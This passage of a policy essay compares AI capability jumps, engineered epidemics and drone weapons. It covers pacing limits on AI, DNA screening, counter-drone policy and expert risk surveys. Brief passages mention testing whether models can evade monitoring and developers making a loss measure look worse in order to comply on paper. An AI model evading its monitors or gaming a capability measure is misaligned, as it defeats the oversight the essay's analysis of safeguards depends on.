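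Thresholds in a company's safety policy state in advance which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. They are meant to make such decisions depend less on how people feel at the time, but the company writes the thresholds, interprets the evidence and can change the policy later. Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress shows how much room for judgement is left. METR thought models had plausibly crossed it in July, but Anthropic did not announce that it had met the threshold until November. A threshold is still better than no commitment, because outsiders can ask why a company hasn't acted on it.

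### The US framework of June 2026

The US government's main step has been an executive order issued at the start of June. Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* that it asks AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. The arrangement is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

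Officials finished the framework for testing AI models by their 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a test of hacking ability. CBS News reported in September that the framework was still secret, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

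The system may be less voluntary in practice than it sounds. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system and points out that nobody outside it knows which models it covers. The power to make a company withdraw a model is a strong remedy, but companies can't plan around secret rules, and the public can't check whether officials apply them consistently.

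The framework also seems to fit a capability jump rather badly. A model that speeds up AI research could be dangerous without being an exceptional hacker, and its developer could use it for that research before offering it to anyone. The 30-day review is short when progress is fast. If progress is twice as fast as before, the developer's other work advances as much during the review as it used to in two months.

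### Limits on the pace of AI

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree not to exceed certain levels of capability until they can understand and monitor what their models do. On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* and proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, but a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one.

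OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, called pretraining. For each piece of text, the model gives a probability to what comes next. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, then over $N$ pieces

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

where $L$ is the pretraining loss. A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and one that always gave it a quarter would have a perplexity of 4. Lower is better. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that loss has held up well as a measure of progress while many tests have become obsolete. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures to start the process, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*,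 welcomed this as a real sacrifice, since it tells competitors where OpenAI stands.

Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit. Constantin points out that they also didn't say who would check that companies followed the rules or what would happen to a company that broke them. Without these details the proposal can't yet reduce the risk, although agreeing on a measure is probably a necessary start.

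Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to collaborate, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first is that it misses the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback on the results. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures for four OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

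| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 score 22 points apart with almost no difference in loss. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet show a smaller gap, scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly identical loss. This is a serious fault in a remedy against jumps, because the move to reasoning models is the clearest recent jump in the public data, and a limit on loss would hardly have detected it.

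Kaplan's second objection is that companies could make the measured loss look worse without making a model weaker, so they could comply on paper while giving up almost nothing. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese-language account, adds that Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

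Lorica points out another difficulty, that companies could use the time at a limit to find better ways to train models. If a company waits a year at a limit while its methods improve, the next model it trains after getting permission to continue could contain a year's progress in one step. By AI Impacts' formula this wouldn't be a jump, because the company would only have caught up with its old trend, but its safeguards would have to handle the whole year's gain at once. Small, frequent increases in the limit would avoid this better than large, rare ones.

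These objections are good reasons not to use loss alone but weaker reasons to ignore it, especially since the usual alternative, the amount of computing used in training, also has problems. Faisal reports that Anthropic disclosed training most of its 2026 Claude models, including some of the most advanced, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. California's SB-53 uses that threshold to define frontier models, so the law may not cover some of the systems it was written for. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member who doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than the amount of computing alone.

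Kaplan would combine a measure of the finished model's capability, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded auditors would verify the results. Combining measures seems right, because a company would find it harder to look weak on all of them than on one. But METR and Anthropic found the speedup hard to estimate, even with access to internal data.

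Anthropic has started to slow its AI development a little. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, and the wait could grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). It also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model (Landymore, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, 2026).

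A 14-day wait is too short to offset much of the acceleration it is meant to restrain. Claude Opus 4.6 came out about 76 days after its predecessor. If all progress stopped for 14 days in each cycle of that length, the cycle would take 18% longer. Cancelling a doubling of pace would require a wait as long as the cycle itself. The real slowdown would be smaller than 18%, because researchers can keep working with the older model. The wait might still be worthwhile because it gives time for testing, and lengthening an existing wait is easier than introducing one in an emergency.

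Getting everyone to agree is likely to be harder than choosing a measure. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it is. Having only a few companies makes negotiation easier, but it also means that one refusal can undermine the agreement, since a company that keeps going soon overtakes those that stopped. Chinese developers would have to take part too. Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He favours coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips.

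### Preventing an engineered epidemic

The remedies for engineered organisms work at different stages, from a person's first question to an AI to the last infection of an epidemic, so if one fails, another may still work. But as with Fouchier's safeguards, they protect as well as multiplying their failure rates suggests only if they fail for unrelated reasons.

A company can train an AI model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its answers and close the accounts of people who misuse it. SB-53 requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but does not specify which biological questions a model must refuse, so companies mostly choose their own safeguards. The filters sometimes block legitimate questions from biologists. Evidence of the safeguards' effect on attacks comes mainly from forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, estimates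 that safeguards and mandatory screening together would bring the annual risk of a large epidemic down to 0.4%, close to the 0.3% baseline. The Active Site trial used models without filters, so it did not measure the filters' effect. A future trial could do so fairly cheaply by adding a group that uses the models as the public gets them.

Screening DNA orders is the next barrier. Researchers routinely buy synthetic DNA, and a supplier can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic material. Companies began developing screening software in the mid-2000s and used it voluntarily. The US government attached screening conditions to research funding in April 2024, and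 an executive order in May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace them, according to ASPR's *OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

The replacement policy came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that anyone who receives federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

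The rule does well on checking compliance. Suppliers used to vouch for their own compliance, but NIST will now test both the software and the suppliers. The penalties are also substantial, since an offender can lose federal funding for up to five years and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. However, the rule binds only recipients of federal money, and a later administration can change it.

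Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could put screening into law, and NTI wants Congress to merge them into one that covers every supplier. The House bill went to committee after its introduction on 31 August, according to Policy Soup's bill tracker, *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, as did leaders of American synthetic DNA companies, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Responsible suppliers have a commercial reason to support a mandate, since screening costs money and their competitors may not be paying for it.

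The UK, the EU and New Zealand have begun similar efforts. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) argues that American rules might spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want to sell in the United States would have to meet them. Very few governments would then need to cooperate. Hopkins also warns of deadlock in Congress and of suppliers gaining too much influence over their regulators.

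*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out what the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio would count as success by 2030. More than 80% of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, 90% would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and buying DNA would remain cheap and easy for legitimate customers. Testers can find out whether suppliers meet these targets, although publishing the results in full would be unwise. Even if every supplier passed, the effect on epidemics would remain uncertain. In the GovAI model, screening lowers the number of people who could make a virus without being stopped. If screening halved that number, the annual risk with advanced AI would fall from 1.0% to about 0.5%, but testing suppliers cannot establish whether a reduction that large is realistic.

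### Overseeing research, and limiting an epidemic once it starts

Screening does little to prevent accidents, because the laboratories most likely to have them are often legitimate customers. Reducing that risk requires oversight of the research itself. The executive order of May 2025 ended federal funding in countries such as China and Iran for dangerous experiments that make pathogens more harmful or transmissible, and suspended it elsewhere until a new policy was in place. Like the screening policy, the order works through federal funding. It also required a strategy for overseeing research without federal funding, but enforcing that strategy would probably need new legislation.

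Few laboratories do the riskiest work. In a 2017 count, 14 were doing the relevant bird flu research. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, stopping the work at half of them would lower the annual chance of a pandemic by between 0.07 and 0.7 percentage points. The upper figure is close to the 0.85 points that advanced AI adds in the GovAI model. On Fouchier's figures, stopping would achieve almost nothing and would deprive health officials of useful knowledge about which viruses threaten people. The value of stopping therefore depends on whose estimate is right, which better data on laboratory safety could largely settle. Mirror life is an easier case because little would be lost by giving it up.

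If prevention fails, early detection gives governments more time to respond. Health authorities can look for unfamiliar viruses in sewage or in samples from travellers without waiting for doctors to notice unusual patients. When infections double every $T$ days, an outbreak found $d$ days sooner has infected $2^{d/T}$ times fewer people. With a doubling time of five days, finding it two weeks sooner means about seven times fewer infections. This helps only if governments act on the warning, and some may hesitate to close schools or borders over a few hundred cases.

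Cooperation is harder to secure here. The International Health Regulations require nearly every country to tell the World Health Organization about a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it, but the organisation can't compel a government to look for one or punish it for not reporting one. The United States rejected the latest amendments to these rules in 2025 and left the organisation in January 2026.

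Vaccines are the remedy with the best measured effect. Modellers at Imperial College London estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year. But the first people outside clinical trials got them eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, when the reported death toll had passed 1.5 million. If a catastrophe is defined as at least one million deaths, the vaccines came too late to prevent one, despite the lives they saved. Expected deaths are therefore a much fairer measure of this remedy than the probability of crossing a threshold.

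The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to shorten the wait for a vaccine to 100 days. Progress depends mainly on budgets, which can shrink. In August 2025 the US health department wound down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. Companies can adapt mRNA vaccines to a new virus faster than any other kind.

Protective equipment can work from the first day, and nobody needs to know what the organism is. An N95 mask filters out at least 95% of test particles in a laboratory, though it does less on a person who wears it badly or takes it off to eat. Protection doesn't have to be perfect to stop an epidemic. If each infected person would normally infect $r$ others, the outbreak shrinks once precautions prevent more than

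$$1-\frac{1}{r}$$

of those infections. For $r = 2.5$ that is 60%. Masks for essential workers, cleaner indoor air and isolation of the sick could reach this together even if none of them could alone. The main obstacle is that someone has to buy the equipment years in advance, for an emergency that may never come.

### Why a state programme is harder to stop

Most measures against a lone attacker deny them something they need, such as an AI company's help, a supplier's goods or access to a university laboratory. These measures work less well against a government, which can train its own scientists and run its own laboratories and AI models, and which employs the officials who would enforce the rules. In the formula, $s$ for screening is therefore larger when more of the risk comes from individuals rather than states. The GovAI model leaves out states, so the risk reduction it implies applies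 only to the risk from other attackers.

Law alone has not stopped states from developing biological weapons either. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans them, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The convention has no inspectors, and negotiations on how to verify compliance collapsed in 2001 after the United States withdrew its support. Inspection would be difficult anyway, because making vaccines requires much of the same equipment and knowledge as making weapons.

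Deterrence is more promising against states than against individuals, but it depends on identifying the attacker, which is especially hard in an epidemic. Some defences work regardless of who is responsible. A stockpile of masks protects people equally well against a virus from a foreign army, a careless laboratory or nature. An assessor who is unsure whether states or individuals pose the main danger therefore has a good reason to prefer such defences to restrictions on access.

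### Defending against drones

A government can build counter-drone defences at home without anyone else's agreement, which is a rare advantage. These defences were tested on a large scale in April 2024, when Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel. Israel's military said that it and its allies stopped 99% of them. That figure comes from one of the parties, and Israel had hours of warning and help from several friendly air forces. A city taken by surprise would do much worse, so Weaver's doubts about protecting cities still stand.

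Drone defences can be useful even if they stop only some of the weapons. If harm grows in proportion to the number of weapons, a defence that stops half of them prevents roughly half of the deaths. Partial precautions work less well against an epidemic, because those that fall just short of the level needed to contain it may only delay many of the infections.

Police need legal authority as well as equipment to disable drones. In the United States, only a few federal agencies had that authority until December 2025, when Congress extended it to trained state and local police. Congress had reasons to wait, since jamming can disrupt other radio signals, a falling drone can hurt someone, and nearly all the drones that police encounter belong to careless hobbyists. Nobody has measured how well police would cope with a mass drone attack, though exercises could provide some evidence.

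### Why drones are hard to restrict

Export controls work best on things that few countries make and few people need, whereas small drones are widely made and widely used. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among 35 states, concentrates on missiles and drones that can carry half a tonne for at least 300 kilometres, which is far beyond what small drones can do. China restricted exports of some drones and parts in 2023 and banned the export of civilian drones for military purposes, yet Russia and Ukraine have since used millions of drones. Controls may have raised prices and caused delays, but they did not keep the weapons scarce.

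Farmers use drones to spray crops, rescue teams use them to find missing people, and builders use them to inspect roofs. Many drone parts also go into toys and phones. A rule strict enough to stop a determined buyer would burden a very large number of harmless buyers, whereas DNA screening affects far fewer people, most of whom hardly notice it.

Military uses make restriction harder still. Countries that fear a stronger neighbour have seen Ukraine rely on cheap drones to hold off a larger army, and they are unlikely to give up such weapons just because someone might one day misuse them. Armies also want more autonomy because trained pilots are scarce. Autonomy depends largely on software, so an inspector examining a stored drone may be unable to tell whether a person will choose its targets. Nuclear programmes are easier to inspect because they need rare materials and large buildings.

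### The UN conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states finished a review conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty, according to the legal news site Jurist. The convention works by consensus, so a few states can block what most others want.

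The conference gave a group of government experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons. States will decide after the drafting whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it.

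The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Supporters of a treaty replied that the people who wrote those laws did not have automated targeting in mind. Switzerland's ambassador, who presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

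A text drafted by experts from all sides would be worth having, and a group told to write an instrument has a more definite task than one that only discusses the problem. But nothing restrains anyone in the meantime. Even if states choose a binding protocol in 2028, it will take effect only six months after 20 of them have accepted it, and only for those that have.

Supporters of a drone treaty could also negotiate it elsewhere without the states that object, as governments did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. That ban gained more than 160 members, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared a Russian attack. A drone treaty made this way would probably lack the largest producers and lose other members when they felt most threatened.

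A treaty would reduce the risk of the feared attack mainly by making it less likely that factories turn out huge numbers of weapons suited to massacres. Massacring civilians is already illegal, and another prohibition won't deter an attacker willing to do it. In the invented example of a 0.15% risk per decade, halving the chance of mass production would lower the risk to 0.075%, compared with 0.015% for the good defences. Real figures could be very different, but defences have the further advantage of not needing Russian or American consent.

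### The three routes side by side

The table below applies the five questions to all three routes. Entries marked "evidence" are based on a published record, a test or the text of a rule, and those marked "judgement" are based on inference. An entry based on evidence can still be a poor guide to a catastrophe, because most of the evidence comes from much smaller events.

| Question | Capability jump | Engineered organism | Small weapons |
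|---|---|---|---|
| How few actors must cooperate? | A handful of companies, and probably the US and Chinese governments (judgement) | 14 laboratories in the 2017 count of one risky kind of research (evidence); many suppliers and governments for the other measures (judgement) | One government for defence at home (judgement); at least the 95 countries with military drones for a worldwide ban (evidence) |
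| Can anyone check compliance? | Partly: METR saw internal data, but Anthropic redacted much of it (evidence) | Yes for certified DNA suppliers, which NIST will test; no inspectors for state programmes (evidence) | Hardly, since autonomy is mostly software (judgement) |
| Does it block legitimate uses? | It delays useful models by weeks or more (judgement) | Very little for screening and masks, more for limits on research (judgement) | A great deal for limits on drones, little for defences (judgement) |
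| Will it work before the danger arrives? | Doubtful: progress has already sped up, and no shared limit exists (evidence for both facts, judgement for the conclusion) | US screening rules take full effect in October 2027, and COVID-19 vaccines came after the first million deaths (evidence) | Some defences exist now, but experts will be drafting treaty text until 2028 (evidence) |
| Has anyone measured its effect? | Tests measure what models can do, but nobody has measured how far any limit lowers the risk (judgement) | Yes for vaccines (evidence); only forecasts for AI safeguards combined with screening (judgement) | Yes for some wartime defences (evidence); not for a surprise attack on a city (judgement) |

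## Ranking the three risks and checking the ranking

Knowing how far effort could lower a risk is of little use without an estimate of how large the risk is. Researchers have compared catastrophic risks several times since 2008, but only the oldest comparison has a separate figure for each of the three routes.

### Four ratings of catastrophic risks, 2008 to 2024

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, collected answers from people at a conference on such risks in Oxford that July. The participants gave their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Three of the questions come close to the three routes, and their median answers were:

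| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |

Engineered pandemics rank first at a million deaths, tie for first at a billion and rank last at extinction. The participants apparently thought that a pandemic would usually stop well short of killing everyone, and that an AI disaster often wouldn't. Dividing the median estimates for extinction by those for a million deaths suggests that roughly one in 15 pandemics that killed a million people would kill everyone, compared with one in two AI disasters of that size.

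Sandberg and Bostrom advised treating the results with caution. They left out blank answers, which would have pushed the medians up if some of those blanks meant zero. The questions also covered deaths from the single biggest engineered pandemic but total deaths from AI, so two pandemics that killed 600,000 people each would not have passed the million mark. The high figures for small weapons were about a nanotechnology that still doesn't exist, so they are of little use for judging drones.

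In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following century at one in 10 from unaligned AI and one in 30 from engineered pandemics. He gave no separate figure for nanotechnology, but grouped it with several other human-made risks, such as dystopian governments, and put the whole group at one in 50. These estimates are one person's judgement, and Ord warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. The risk from AI could therefore be as low as 3% and the risk from engineered pandemics as high as 10%, so even the order of those two is uncertain.

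The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, who made their own forecasts, then joined teams and tried to persuade each other. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity, about 800 million people, within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that every group considered biological risks less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause either outcome. The tournament had no comparable question about drones.

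Also in 2022, the US Congress passed a law requiring an expert assessment of global catastrophic risks (Pielke, *Global Existential Risks*, 2024). The resulting RAND report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), examined AI, severe pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes, but did not treat small weapons as a separate hazard. It defined a global catastrophe as something that significantly harms or sets back human civilisation at a global scale. This definition suits a government planning for many kinds of disaster, but it includes no number of deaths, so readers could disagree about whether an epidemic that killed a million people would qualify.

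### The 2026 Delphi study

The most recent attempt, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), covers only risks from AI. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, a survey in several rounds in which experts see each other's anonymous answers and may revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts finished all of them.

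For each risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something less tangible such as the global collapse of democracy. The experts did this twice, once assuming business as usual and once assuming that organisations and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the average probabilities of catastrophe for five of the 24:

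| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The half-point gap between the top two risks is too small to rank them, since their 95% intervals overlap heavily (16.9% to 26.4% and 15.1% to 27.5%). Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and 120 claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities and 84 in weapons and cyberattacks. Specialists in a risk may well worry more about it than their colleagues do. When the researchers asked all 272 experts to pick the three risks that concerned them most, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, while 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities, fewer than chose power centralization or disinformation.

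Neither of the two highest figures corresponds to one of the three routes. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI as a tool, so it combines autonomous drones, biological weapons and malware in a single number. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. Those abilities could come from steady progress as well as from a sudden jump. The study doesn't cover laboratory accidents unrelated to AI.

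The two categories also overlap. The researchers acknowledge that an AI helping someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both, so adding the figures to get 42.5% would count some disasters twice.

A similar mistake is possible with all 24 risks. The experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85%. But if the experts had much the same few disasters in mind each time, it could be as low as 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk. The researchers warn that they did not ask about this combined probability and that the outcomes are likely to be correlated.

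### Two estimates on one scale

Someone who sets the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks beside the Forecasting Research Institute's 1.5% for a large epidemic might conclude that the first is 14 times as likely. But the 21% covers five years and the 1.5% covers one. If a risk is the same every year, a probability $P$ over $n$ years corresponds to an annual probability of

$$1-(1-P)^{1/n}$$

For 21% over five years, this is $1-0.79^{1/5}$, or about 4.6%. Going the other way, 1.5% a year is about 7.3% over five years. The gap shrinks from 14-fold to about threefold on either scale. The same conversion works for the other published figures:

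| Estimate | Per year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks, business as usual | 4.6% | 21.0% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks, with mitigation | 2.5% | 12% |
| Large human-caused epidemic, if AI matches top virologists | 1.5% | 7.3% |
| Large human-caused epidemic, baseline | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Even the threefold gap can't be used to compare the two dangers, because the estimates have almost nothing in common except the period they cover. They differ most in what they count as a catastrophe. A cyberattack that did as much damage as Hurricane Katrina in 2005, about $125 billion, would be catastrophic on the Delphi study's scale. But Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people, and the epidemic study counted only epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths.

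The study's two numerical thresholds are also far apart in value. US government departments typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so a million deaths equate to over $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. An expert could therefore give a high probability of catastrophe while expecting hardly any mass killing.

Some other differences have the opposite effect. The epidemic study's threshold for deaths is a tenth of the Delphi study's, and its estimate includes every human-caused epidemic, even those in which AI played no part. Its 1.5% is also conditional, whereas the 21% is a forecast for the world as the experts expected it to develop without extra safeguards.

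The Delphi figure is an average, and the epidemic figure is a median. If five experts answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 80%, their median is 5% but their average is 21.6%. A few very worried people can raise the average a lot without changing the median. When opinions vary as widely as they do about catastrophes, the choice between the two can easily account for a threefold gap.

The 21% estimate quite possibly implies a smaller risk of an epidemic than the 7.3% estimate. If deadly epidemics make up a fifth of the 21%, and cyberattacks, other weapons and financial losses make up the rest, the implied risk of an epidemic is 4.2% over five years, well below 7.3%. The Delphi study gives no such breakdown, so nobody can calculate the real share.

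### A hundredfold disagreement

The 2022 tournament avoided many of these problems by asking everyone the same questions with the same definitions. Its two groups still gave very different answers. These are the medians for outcomes by 2100, where "experts" means specialists in the risk concerned:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
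| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% | 0.8% | 3% | 3.8 |
| Engineered pathogen causes extinction | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |

Experts and superforecasters disagree modestly about the chance that an engineered pathogen kills 1% of humanity, but enormously about the chance that one causes extinction. Most of their disagreement is therefore about what happens after a pandemic has already become the worst in history. The experts' medians imply that about one in three pandemics that kill a tenth of humanity would end in extinction, while the superforecasters' medians imply about one in 80. The hundredfold gap between their extinction estimates matters little for deciding how much to spend on guarding against an epidemic that kills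 a million people.

The expert figures for catastrophe and extinction from pathogens also come from very few people. Fourteen biological risk experts began the tournament, eight of them graduate students, and only seven answered the final survey, compared with 73 superforecasters. With seven answers, the median is just the fourth-highest answer. The institute had recruited some experts through organisations that work on existential risk, and Williams said in a reply to a reader that the group was probably more concerned about such outcomes than, for example, attendees at a global health security conference would be.

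Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* says the plan was to have experts and superforecasters talk to each other so that they would converge on good predictions, but they didn't converge. They had less opportunity to do so on pathogens than on other subjects. The institute worried that written arguments about how a pathogen might kill a tenth of humanity could spread dangerous ideas, so it asked those questions only in private surveys before and after the tournament. Between the two surveys, the superforecasters lowered their estimate of extinction about tenfold, while the experts raised theirs slightly.

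The experts' answers are hard to reconcile. Their median forecast for the number of biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, while the superforecasters' medians added up to about 0.19, mostly from attacks by states. Yet the experts gave a higher probability than the superforecasters did that an engineered pathogen would kill 800 million people. Williams suggests that the experts may not have considered their answers together, or may have been thinking of a route the questions left out, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. If they were thinking of an AI releasing a pathogen, part of what they called biological risk is also AI risk, and adding it to an estimate of AI risk would count it twice. Some experts may also have expected most of the danger to come after 2050.

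The tournament's arguments explain why a superforecaster might choose a very low number. Most participants estimated how often biological attacks happen by counting only those that had caused the stated number of deaths, which gave a starting rate of zero for most of the questions about attacks. Many also doubted that anyone would want a weapon that could kill its own users, though this objection doesn't apply to laboratory accidents. One forecaster pointed out that bullets, poisons and nuclear weapons "are more easily aimed at the intended target".

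### What forecasters' track records can settle

The groups' past accuracy gives little reason to prefer one over the other. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts had been almost equally accurate on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025.

The superforecasters and the experts had both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On four tests of AI ability, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. But expecting faster change made the experts less accurate about hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They predicted it would cost $3.50 a kilogram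 in 2024 and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but the price was $7.50.

The institute then checked whether the more accurate forecasters held different views about catastrophes. It found no meaningful correlation, so nobody can use these results to decide between 1% and 0.01%. Humanity's survival to 2100 would also be weak evidence, favouring the superforecasters' 0.4% estimate of the risk of extinction from AI over the experts' 3% by a factor of only 1.03.

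The record on AI progress gives one reason to raise the superforecasters' estimate. They more than quadrupled their figure for extinction from AI when they assumed that artificial general intelligence, or something similarly transformative, would arrive by 2070. They also gave only a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that such AI exists. Someone who trusts their judgement about danger but thinks they underestimated the pace of AI progress should therefore put the risk above 1.5% rather than at 0.38%. That narrows the gap with the experts' 3% from a factor of about eight to a factor of less than two.

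In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found a similar pattern in who had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, and AI experts less. The leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 had also been too slow.

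Forecasters have done better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that most of the median forecasts in a survey about 2025 were close. The respondents expected the best model to score 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and it scored 40.7%. Their worst miss was in hacking, a skill that is relevant to catastrophic risk. They expected a score of 62% on Cybench, a hacking test, and the result was 82%.

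All of these results are about how capable AI becomes, not what people manage to do with it. The closest test of what people can do with AI is the Active Site laboratory trial, where forecasters greatly overestimated how much it would help beginners. So it would be wrong to multiply every risk estimate by some factor just because forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve.

AI may eventually help check the ranking. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But comparing the three routes depends heavily on conditional questions, such as how likely an epidemic would be if AI reached a certain ability, and the forecasters' performance on these is still unknown.

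### How the order changes

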